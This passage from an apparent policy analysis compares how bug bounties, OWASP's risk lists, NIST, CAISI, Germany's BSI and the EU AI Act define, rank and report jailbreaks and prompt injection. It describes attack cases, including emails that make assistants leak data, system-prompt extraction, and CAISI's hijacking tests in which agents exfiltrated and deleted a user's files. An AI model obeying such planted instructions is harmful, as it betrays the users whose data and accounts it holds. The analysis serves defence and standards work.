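The problems of impact and duplicates are easier to solve in a narrower programme, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic run for biology. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (undated) receive harmful questions about biological threats and look for a *universal jailbreak*, one technique that works across many such questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new one, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that it was raising its reward for a universal biological jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

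These rewards are several times the $8,000 that Microsoft offers for the most serious flaws in the Copilot category that includes prompt injection. A company may therefore still value reports of jailbreaks highly even if its main bounty excludes them. The companies pay for jailbreaks that could contribute to a catastrophe and can ignore the many that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine.

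The names of attacks have little to do with this division of work. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* lists universal jailbreaks under the heading of vulnerabilities but directs reports of security flaws to a separate channel. Other organisations pay for different kinds of reports. The "prompt injection" class at 0DIN, a third-party bounty programme, includes attacks that override safety mechanisms. Someone could therefore submit an attack to 0DIN as a prompt injection even though OpenAI's safety bounty excludes it as a jailbreak.

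### Rating a jailbreak

Companies that accept jailbreak reports also have to decide how serious each jailbreak is, but they have no common scale like CVSS. This became a problem in the dispute over the US export controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. In the reported jailbreak, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws.

People described the finding in incompatible ways. Kahn (2026) reported it in Fortune as a security vulnerability, and the article's photo caption called it a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and had read the researchers' paper, denied that it bypassed the safeguards at all. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had only done the kind of code repair that defenders need every day.

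Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* used the word "jailbreak" but pointed out that other public models could find the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless requests for help with code.

Agreement on the word would not have told the government how dangerous the technique was. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale considers four things:

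- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, which they may then raise but not lower. If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, it gets level 0 whatever its other scores would have been.

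Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated highly if it had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could. It would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This method makes sense as a measure of added danger, but a rating can become outdated when a competitor releases a new model. The method also favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, the finding that took Anthropic's products off the market would start at level 0.

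### A channel for other flaws

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies should accept reports of flaws in AI systems even when they aren't conventional security bugs. They proposed standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send a report to every company affected by the flaw. Under such a system, someone who reported a discriminatory or dangerous answer wouldn't have to present it as a security flaw to get a response.

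Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they linked to the companies in their study, but only 5% of the companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news reports, so they probably over-represent problems that journalists find interesting. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least provide a way to report these problems and track the results, but they don't argue that bounties should pay for all of them.

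Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI promise researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of the policies that don't mention it. Researchers whose work falls outside a programme's scope may be unsure whether the promise covers them.

Reporting is also harder when a product uses another company's model. In its Copilot rules, Microsoft tells finders to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Someone who jailbreaks Copilot through a weakness in one of those models could follow that instruction, only to find that OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. They could still report the harmful content to Microsoft, but the Copilot bounty wouldn't pay for it. A shared system like the one Longpre and colleagues propose would send one report to both companies.

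The private jailbreak bounties make it harder for researchers to share their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without the company's permission, even after it has been fixed. This keeps dangerous techniques away from people who would misuse them, but it also means that a participant who finds that a jailbreak works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor. Anthropic's security bounty, by contrast, explicitly allows researchers to report similar flaws to other companies.

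## How OWASP's risk lists define and rank prompt injection

Many companies start from a ranked list when deciding which kinds of security flaw to look for. The best-known list for language models comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that offers free advice on software security. OWASP has long published a Top 10 of risks to web applications, and in 2023 it added one for applications built on language models.

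Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, notes that OWASP's lists have no legal force but that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. OWASP's definitions can therefore reach many people who have never read the research behind them. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition, but OWASP has repeatedly reworded the entry and changed how it classifies jailbreaking.

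### How OWASP makes the list

Volunteers write the list. In its July 2023 preview, OWASP (2023) reported that the project had attracted over 370 people in its first month, more than 100 of them active contributors. Steve Wilson led the project, whose members included security specialists, AI researchers, developers and business leaders. In every edition before 2026, practitioners ranked the risks by vote alone because there were few incidents to count. OWASP's current list for web applications, by contrast, draws on data about more than 2.8 million applications.

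OWASP (2026) reports that the project now has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn and that people downloaded the 2026 edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. Some contributors, such as Palo Alto Networks, sell protection against the risks on the list, and Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam. Such companies know the attacks well, but they also benefit when buyers worry about them. That makes it more valuable to check the list against real incidents, though it doesn't show that anyone voted for commercial reasons.

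### The first entry from 2023 to 2026

In the July 2023 preview, OWASP defined prompt injection as manipulating a trusted model with crafted input through any of several channels. An injection was direct if "the attacker influences the LLM's input" and indirect if a poisoned data source affected the model. Someone who plants text in a web page also influences the model's input, so the direct category includes the indirect one. The definition doesn't mention jailbreaking, and the three attack scenarios all involve instructions planted in a web page or a CV. But any crafted input that manipulates a model fits the definition, so all six cases count as injections.

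OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 a month later. According to its summary slides, direct injections "overwrite system prompts", and an attacker carries them out by "adversarially prompting the system prompt". The second phrase is strange because the attacker prompts the model, not the system prompt. Version 1.1, preserved in OWASP's *LLM01*, instead describes the attacker as "jailbreaking" the system prompt. In that version, direct injections are "also known as 'jailbreaking'" and occur when a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt.

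This definition equates the two terms. Read strictly, it counts case 3, in which a user gets an application to reveal its system prompt, as jailbreaking. It excludes case 1, in which a user talks a chatbot without a system prompt into producing forbidden content, because there is no system prompt to overwrite or reveal. Most researchers would call case 1 a jailbreak and case 3 something else. Many readers probably assumed that the definition included case 1, since they already knew the word "jailbreaking".

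The remedies in version 1.1 seem aimed mainly at attacks by outsiders. The list advises developers to limit the model's privileges, require a person's approval for sensitive actions, separate outside content from the user's message, treat the model as an untrusted user, and periodically check inputs and outputs. These measures could prevent much of the damage in case 4, where a stranger's email extracts private data. They would do little about case 1, though a periodic check might reveal it afterwards.

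OWASP separated the terms again in the 2025 edition, published in November 2024. The Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, notes that people often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. It defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker gets the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. All six cases are injections under this definition, and cases 1, 5 and 6 are also jailbreaks. The word "entirely" causes some difficulty when a user gets one forbidden answer from a model that still refuses everything else. Read literally, the definition makes this an injection but not a jailbreak, even though it gets past a safety measure.

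The 2025 entry also lists different remedies for the two attacks. Developers can reduce prompt injection through safeguards in the system prompt and in how the application handles input, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. This is close to Willison's reason for keeping the terms apart, although the classification merges them. Under this advice, case 1 is mostly for the model's maker to fix.

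OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its risk list on 3 August 2026. It defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. In Respan's summary, a direct injection comes from the user or someone with the user's access, and an indirect one comes from outside content that the user "neither wrote nor saw". Jailbreaking is now a subset of direct injection in which the attacker aims to make the model violate its safety protocols.

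That change affects case 5, in which a web page makes a model produce forbidden content. Under the 2025 definition, this was both an indirect injection and a jailbreak, but under the 2026 definition it is only an indirect injection, because a jailbreak has to be direct. The attack still has to defeat safety training, so the 2025 label gave defenders more information.

The table applies each definition to the six cases. All the entries are injections except where the table says otherwise.

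| Case | July 2023 draft | Version 1.1, 2023 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden content by persuasion | Direct | No clear place | Direct, jailbreak | Direct, jailbreak |
| 2. Translation tool does another task | Direct | Direct, alias jailbreak | Direct | Direct |
| 3. System prompt revealed | Direct | Direct, alias jailbreak | Direct; also has its own entry | Direct; also has its own entry |
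| 4. Email extracts data | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| 5. Web page elicits forbidden content | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect, jailbreak | Indirect |
| 6. Optimised string | Direct | No clear place | Direct, jailbreak | Direct, jailbreak |

Case 3 has belonged to two entries since the 2025 edition, when OWASP added "System Prompt Leakage" to the list. The 2026 edition renames that entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and widens it to include tool descriptions and the policy documents that the application retrieves. OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover all of this and to keep no secrets in it.

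The 2026 wording also doesn't clearly classify text that a victim pastes without seeing it, like the invisible instructions that started the dispute of early 2024. The injection is direct in that the user supplies the text, but indirect in that the user neither wrote nor saw it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a legitimate user's input can also be an injection, with no attacker involved, so the chatbot that turned into a witty gerbil would count.

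### The 2026 ranking

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked the practitioners' vote against incidents for the first time. Eight of the ten entries changed position, though not always because of the incidents. For example, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the software-security company Mend.io, attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the vote.

| Risk | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
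| Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave as its developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts data the model learns from or retrieves | 4 | 5 |
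| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up too much computing or money | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or programs believe the model's wrong output | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | The system prompt or other hidden material leaks | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the search that selects documents for the model | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

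The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the team built classifiers to read them. The classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records (86%). OWASP then gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter:

final score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

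The project leads gave the vote most of the weight so that one year of noisy incident data couldn't overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incident data still counts for a quarter, which is enough to move an entry when the two measures are far apart. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose two places.

By contrast, practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten by incidents alone. If each incident counted only once, a category in eleventh place could contain at most an eleventh of the 6,639 incidents, or about 600.

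OWASP probably applied the weights to scores that reflected how far apart the entries were, because plain rank positions can hardly have produced its list. Injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents, so its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure was presumably second in both, since the vote and the incidents agreed about it, and its average of 2 would have put it in first place. With scores, injection would stay ahead as long as its lead over disclosure in the vote was more than a third of disclosure's lead over it in the incidents, measured on the same scale.

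### Why the record contains so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it explains that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the public count understates the danger.

This could be true, but OWASP's leads and their supporters have given only weak evidence for it. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, more successful attacks should be reaching the databases. The two statements are compatible only if companies prevent harm in some other way, for instance by limiting what a model can do after a successful injection. OWASP recommends such limits, but most companies probably haven't set them yet, since excessive permissions moved up to third place in the same edition.

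Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, and have done so for much longer. If defences reduce the number of recorded incidents, they should reduce it for leaks too, but disclosure ranked high in both the vote and the incident data. Perhaps leaks are so common that many still happen despite good defences. To support its explanation, OWASP could show that injections are rarer in well-defended products than in poorly defended ones, or that injections made up a smaller share of incidents as defences improved.

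The count could also be low because of how the classifiers filed the incidents. An attack that begins with prompt injection can end in disclosure, so it fits both categories. In case 4, the assistant follows a stranger's instruction instead of the user's, and private data leaves the account. A classifier that must choose one category could reasonably choose either. If the assistant also had an unneeded permission to send email, excessive agency would be a third option.

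Some of OWASP's other entries overlap with prompt injection. In OWASP's slides for version 1.0, the only attack scenario under excessive agency is an indirect injection, in which a malicious email tricks a personal assistant into sending spam. The July 2023 draft described insecure output handling, now last on the list, as a type of prompt injection, but OWASP had dropped that idea by the time of the version 1.0 slides. According to Respan's summary of the 2026 entry, excessive agency allows damaging actions "regardless of what caused the model to misbehave", so the cause can be an injected instruction.

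The source records may also lead classifiers to choose disclosure. For example, Microsoft's record of EchoLeak describes an information disclosure and doesn't use the term "prompt injection". Reports from victims could be even less informative, because a company usually knows that data leaked before it knows how. The 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't sort may include some injections for the same reason.

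A hypothetical example shows how much the filing rule can matter. Suppose 1,000 incidents are sorted into eleven categories, and injection played a part in 225 of the incidents. In 120 of these it led to a leak, in 90 it led an agent to misuse a tool, and in 15 it had no effect that belongs to another category.

| Category | Filed by effect | Filed by cause | Filed under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 220 | 220 | 220 |
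| Sensitive information disclosure | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Excessive agency | 170 | 80 | 170 |
| Prompt injection | 15 | 225 | 225 |
| Seven others, with 20 to 110 each | 395 | 395 | 395 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| Rank of prompt injection | 11th | 1st | 1st |

Injection moves from last place to first when incidents are filed by cause instead of effect, even though the incidents and the companies' defences are the same in every column. A much smaller change in filing would also alter OWASP's finding. In this example, moving six incidents from disclosure to injection would bring injection into the top ten, because the smallest of the other categories has only 20.

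ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) all give the numbers of incidents and the weights that OWASP used. None of them describes a rule for classifying an injection that causes a leak, or explains whether one incident could count in two categories.

The vote and the incidents agreed best on disclosure and excessive agency, the two categories most likely to include the effects of injections. Filing by effect would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because leaks and excessive permissions might be common whatever their cause, and practitioners might have noticed this.

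Someone counting prompt injections in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public collection, could find many more by using its OWASP labels than by using its "attack vectors". An incident can have several OWASP labels, and the example record is labelled as both prompt injection and excessive agency. Each incident also has an attack vector, and the options include both "prompt-injection", which is a cause, and "data-exfiltration", which is an effect.

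In June 2026 the *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* collection contained 7,725 incidents, almost the same number as OWASP's, and like OWASP's it draws on databases of vulnerabilities and of harm. Neither its maintainers nor OWASP have said the two collections are the same, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The public collection also counts attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and it has an entry for each type of attack in two testing tools. Enkrypt AI separates demonstrations from real harm in its *Agent Incident Registry* and argues that counts mean nothing when the two are mixed. If OWASP's records include many demonstrations, the defence effect explains less, because researchers can publish an attack on an unprotected system even if other companies defend theirs well.

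Better classifiers alone wouldn't solve this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that, on a pilot sample, Claude Opus 4.6 sorted incidents into five taxonomies at least as consistently as people did, but only after researchers had refined its instructions. A model that follows instructions this well will sort incidents by cause or by effect, whichever its instructions specify.

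OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injections, but OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all exclude them from the bounties that cover ordinary AI flaws. Few jailbreaks are therefore likely to reach a vulnerability database, so a large part of OWASP's first category may be missing from these databases for reasons unrelated to defences or classifiers.

None of this affected prompt injection's rank, since the vote kept it in first place. The reason for the low incident count matters more to readers who draw conclusions from the count. Invicti, which sells application-security tools, tells them that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working". If injections are instead being recorded as leaks and misused tools, that claim is wrong, and a company that believes it might spend too little on defence.

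OWASP's main recommendation holds under either explanation. The project leads advise companies to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, similarly recommends starting with excessive agency and limiting what a deceived agent can reach. These limits protect the user in case 4 however OWASP classifies the incident.

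### The list for agents and MITRE's catalogue

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, as Invicti notes. Its first entry is about hijacking an agent's goal. Perez and Ribeiro had used "goal hijacking" in 2022 for attacks like case 2, in which a user makes an application do another task. Something an agent reads can also change its goal, so the term on the new list can cover case 4 too.

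OWASP's list for language models applies when the model is one component of an application, and its list for agents applies once the model can use tools, keep memories between sessions and affect other systems. The email assistant in case 4 falls under the list for agents because it can send messages, but it is also a standard example of indirect injection, which is at the top of the list for language models. Excessive agency ranks third on the list for language models, even though the risk arises only when a model has tools or permissions.

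The attack in case 4 could therefore have four OWASP labels: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and the hijacking of an agent's goal. OWASP advises companies to read both lists because neither covers everything. Claw Times reports that OWASP's review of incidents from early 2026 gave each of eight incidents labels from both lists. A company that counts incidents by label will get different totals depending on whether it gives each incident one label or several.

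Mend.io suggests that companies classify their systems by capability instead of by which list they appear on. It recommends asking whether a component can call tools or keep information between sessions, and what it can write to. Mend.io sells tools for making such inventories, but the questions are useful without them. They would also distinguish a chatbot that faces only case 1 from an assistant that faces case 4, regardless of the names used for the attacks.

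An appendix to the 2026 edition matches OWASP's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks. ATLAS has separate entries for prompt injection (AML.T0051) and jailbreaking (AML.T0054), while OWASP puts the two in one entry. Pillar Security found that both frameworks treat jailbreaking as a form of injection.

The separate numbers help with record-keeping. A security team that labels incidents with ATLAS numbers can later count jailbreaks separately from other injections, or add the two together if it prefers OWASP's definition. A team that recorded only OWASP's number would have to reread every report to find out which incidents were jailbreaks.

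### Who repeats OWASP's definitions

The security company A10 Networks explains prompt injection in wording close to OWASP's 2025 edition, as does Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* Trend Micro also repeats that jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. But it defines injection as user input that "unintentionally" alters the model's behaviour, whereas OWASP meant that the input alters it in unintended ways. This small copying error excludes most attackers, who alter the model's behaviour deliberately.

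Others cite OWASP's ranking without adopting its definition. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* cites prompt injection as OWASP's top risk, but describes injection and jailbreaking as "two distinct techniques", each of which can be used to help with the other. Real Python, a site that teaches programming, bases its definition on joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt, as Willison does, and mentions OWASP's broader definition as an alternative. In both cases, the ranking doesn't quite match the definition, because OWASP's practitioners voted on a category that includes jailbreaks.

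Old editions also stay in use. In 2026 CrowdStrike, a large security company, was still presenting version 1.1 of the 2023 list, with OWASP's names as headings so that customers could match them to their own controls and risk registers. The identifier "LLM06" meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. An audit finding with that label and no year is therefore ambiguous, even if everyone agrees on what the risks are called. "LLM01" has always meant prompt injection, so readers can't tell from the number that the definition has changed.

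There is less evidence about audits and purchases. Respan says OWASP's documents appear in procurement questionnaires and audit findings, and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* says testers cite the identifiers in their reports. Both companies have a commercial interest in the list, and neither gives an example in which the definition decided an audit. Respan's product attaches OWASP and ATLAS identifiers to the weaknesses it finds, so the labels do reach customers. OWASP's *Resources Library* offers a guide that matches 51 vulnerabilities to security, governance and compliance frameworks, which makes it easy for an auditor to adopt OWASP's categories.

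The breadth of OWASP's first entry, LLM01, could mislead a buyer. A tester who has tried only role-play prompts on a chatbot can truthfully report having tested for LLM01, since OWASP counts jailbreaks as injections. The buyer might then install the product as an email assistant, although nobody has tried case 4. Respan advises testers to name the feature that exposes an application to each risk and to report anything they didn't test. For LLM01, this advice would work only if the tester reported on user messages, emails, web pages and tool outputs separately.

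## How standards, guidance and laws name the attacks

Companies that build or use language models have to deal with three kinds of official text. A law such as the EU's AI Act is binding, and a company that breaks it can be fined. A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards body. Companies can usually choose whether to follow it, although a law can give them a strong reason to. Guidance is advice from a public agency, and a company can ignore it without breaking any law.

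Guidance contains the most detailed definitions of jailbreaks and prompt injection. The AI Act uses older and broader terms, and California's law on advanced models mentions neither attack. A definition in guidance can't create a legal duty by itself, but agencies and standards bodies borrow terms from one another, and companies may consult guidance when a law is unclear.

### NIST's two editions

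NIST, the US standards agency, has published two editions of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The "2023" edition came out in January 2024 and the 2025 edition in March 2025. NIST hopes the taxonomy will give other standards a common language, but states in both editions that the document has no legal force.

The 2023 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) defines a direct prompt injection as text from a user that is "intended to alter the behavior of the LLM". Read literally, this covers almost any prompt, since people write prompts to change what a model does. A direct injection is also a jailbreak if its purpose is abuse, such as obtaining malware or propaganda. Willison criticised this classification soon after it appeared.

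The glossary of the same edition has separate entries for "prompt injection" and "prompt injections". The singular entry describes a hacker entering a prompt designed to enable unintended or unauthorised actions, while the plural entry describes malicious instructions that make a system write about a topic its designers prohibited. The plural entry covers case 1, in which a user persuades a chatbot to produce forbidden content, but not case 4, in which a stranger's email makes an assistant send out private data. The singular entry fits the result of case 4 better, although the stranger never enters anything into the model directly.

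The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is clearer. It introduces the term "direct prompting attack" for any attack by a system's main user. Direct prompt injection is now one kind of direct prompting attack, in which the user's text is added to instructions from someone more trusted, such as the application's developer. This is close to Willison's definition. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on the model's output, and it need not be an injection.

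| Case | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden content by persuasion | Direct injection, jailbreak | Direct prompting attack, jailbreak |
| 2. Translation tool does another task | Direct injection | Direct injection, arguably jailbreak |
| 3. System prompt revealed | Direct injection | Direct injection |
| 4. Email extracts data | Indirect injection | Indirect injection |
| 5. Web page elicits forbidden content | Indirect injection; jailbreak by one of two definitions | Indirect injection; jailbreak in the main text but not in the glossary |
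| 6. Optimised string | Direct injection, jailbreak | Direct prompting attack, jailbreak |

NIST has moved from the umbrella usage, in which every jailbreak is an injection, to something near the override usage, in which an injection has to displace a trusted instruction. The new edition doesn't settle Case 2, because its definition of a jailbreak doesn't specify whose restrictions count, and a developer's rule to "only translate" is also a restriction on output.

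Both editions are inconsistent on case 5. In the first, the main text uses "jailbreak" only for direct injections, but the glossary applies it to any injection that gets round a model's safety features. In the second, the glossary limits the term to attacks by the main user, but Vassilev and colleagues also list jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, where the attacker is a third party and the main user is often the victim. They add that such a jailbreak lets the attacker replace the system prompt, which Willison would call an injection.

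Other parts of the 2025 edition also keep the old classification. The index lists the identifier NISTAML.018 as "Prompt Injection", but the same identifier heads the chapter on direct prompting attacks. Prompt injection is also the only attack in the index's category for misuse, the new name for abuse. A security analyst using the index would therefore record case 1 as a prompt injection, while one reading the chapter would record it as a jailbreak. The chapter also recommends safety training against "direct prompt injection", although by the new definition such training mainly defends against jailbreaks.

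In the 2025 edition, a hijacked agent performs the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's, so an assistant that does both clearly counts. This wording avoids the problem with "instead of" in the formal definition by Liu and colleagues.

### Why a US agency writes of "agent hijacking"

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, usually calls attacks like case 4 "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, defines this as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent may read, causing the agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

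CAISI may prefer the term "agent hijacking" because its definition requires a harmful action as well as an indirect injection, and a security agency would want to measure such actions. "Indirect prompt injection" describes only how the text arrives, so it also covers a web page that makes a chatbot talk like a pirate. Case 4 meets the definition of agent hijacking. Case 5 is an indirect injection but not a hijacking, because the model only writes something.

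CAISI used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent based on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting the benchmark's existing attacks. CAISI first spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark. It also added tasks in which the attacker wants the agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send out large amounts of the user's data, or email a phishing link to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent often obeyed the attacker in all three kinds of task.

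They then developed new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute. They designed the attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on others, so that the attacks couldn't succeed just by fitting particular tasks. The strongest existing attack had worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81%. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, although they weren't designed for them.

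Both figures are for the same model, benchmark and definition of the attack. If a law had required companies to test for "agent hijacking", this agent could have looked fairly safe or very unsafe depending on how hard the tester tried. The measurement is old and covers one model, but the problem affects any fixed set of attacks.

CAISI also tried each attack 25 times on five of the attacker's tasks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average chance of at least one success in 25 attempts was 80%. That chance would have been almost 100% if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success. The lower figure suggests that some attacks nearly always fail on some tasks, however often the attacker repeats them. For example, an attack with a 1% chance of success works at least once in 25 independent attempts only 22% of the time.

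The five tasks also differ greatly in how much harm they do. In the mildest, the agent sends an innocuous email to a stranger. In the worst, it emails the user's five largest files to the attacker, deletes the originals and sends the user a ransom demand. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because a single average hides these differences. The innocuous email hardly meets CAISI's definition of hijacking, which requires a harmful action, but it is still useful for testing whether an agent obeys strangers.

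About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* called the same attack "agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection", treating the narrower term as a synonym for the broader one. CAISI still described attacks that aim at harmful actions, so it was unclear whether the terms covered the pirate chatbot and case 5.

The change made no visible difference to what CAISI and its partners studied. They analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, but much more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. A company could use these results to choose a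 model, whatever it called the attacks.

### Germany's "evasion attacks"

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) groups most of the six cases under "evasion attacks", a term it adopted in the second version of its report on generative AI, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024). The first version, from May 2023, used the term "adversarial attacks" on language models. Two months later, the BSI issued a warning, available in English as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (BSI, 2023), about what it called an intrinsic vulnerability in models built into applications.

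The BSI explains its change to "evasion attack" in a footnote. People often use that term and "adversarial attack" interchangeably, but "adversarial attack" tends to mean any attack specific to AI, and NIST uses "evasion attack" for the category the BSI is describing. The BSI therefore followed NIST to try to reduce confusion.

However, NIST uses "evasion" for something else. The edition that the BSI followed has a chapter on evasion only under predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. A typical example is a road sign altered so that a car's software misreads it. NIST puts attacks on language models under generative AI and calls them direct and indirect prompt injection. The 2025 index keeps this division. The BSI took the word from NIST but widened its meaning to cover attacks on language models.

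Alt and colleagues define evasion attacks as changes to a model's input that manipulate its response or get round its protections. They divide them into three kinds:

- *perturbation*, such as misspelling words so that a filter fails to recognise hate speech;
- *prompt injection*, in which a user makes the model depart from its assigned role or the rules it learned in training;
- *indirect prompt injection*, in which the manipulation comes from a third party's material.

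Alt and colleagues give an example of prompt injection in which a user asks for a news article about a scientific study finding that cats are dogs. The model refuses because its maker has told it to produce only harmless and accurate text. The user then claims to be an English teacher who needs a fictional article for a class to translate, and the model writes it. Many researchers would call this a jailbreak. The rule is in instructions placed before the conversation, so the attack is also an injection in the override usage. But Alt and colleagues also count getting round rules learned in training as injection, which makes case 1 an injection too.

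They classify case 3, the extraction of a system prompt, as a privacy attack instead of evasion. Case 4 can belong to both groups, since they note that attackers often use indirect injection to extract a user's chat history. Under the risks of proper use, they have a separate entry for a model that mistakes an ordinary sentence for an instruction without an attack. This entry would cover the chatbot that turned into a witty gerbil.

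The labels matter less for defences. In the 2024 version, the BSI moved all its countermeasures into one chapter because some work against several risks, and added a table matching each measure to the risks it reduces. A developer who misclassifies an attack may still find the right defence.

In November 2025 the BSI published a guide on evasion attacks on language models, and journalists described its subject differently. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) included prompt injections, jailbreaks and adversarial inputs in that subject. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* described only malicious instructions hidden in material such as websites, emails and code files, which leaves out case 1.

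The broader description is probably right. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice about the guide from a German crime-prevention organisation, calls evasion a "broad attack vector" that varies with the attacker's goal, method, position and way into the system. Hussain's *BSI*, a summary on an IT company's blog, reports that the guide sorts attacks by whether a person could make sense of the text. This separates the coherent role-play in case 1 from the incoherent optimised string in case 6, which none of the usages described earlier does. The distinction could be useful to someone building a filter.

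However, The Decoder's narrower description fits some of the guide's advice better. According to Hussain, the BSI suggests starting by limiting the actions a model can take, labeling the data it generates, and separating system instructions from user data. These measures would help much more in case 4 than in case 1. A company that read "evasion" as including jailbreaks and took only these first steps might think it had protected itself against case 1. The guide's longer list does include measures that could help in case 1, such as output filters and further training.

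### The EU AI Act and the meaning of "evasion"

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, also uses the word "evasion". Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against several kinds of attack specific to AI. One kind is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", followed in brackets by "adversarial examples or model evasion".

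The paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks. The European Commission wrote the first draft in April 2021, more than a year before Willison coined the term "prompt injection". That draft already referred to adversarial examples and to inputs that cause mistakes.

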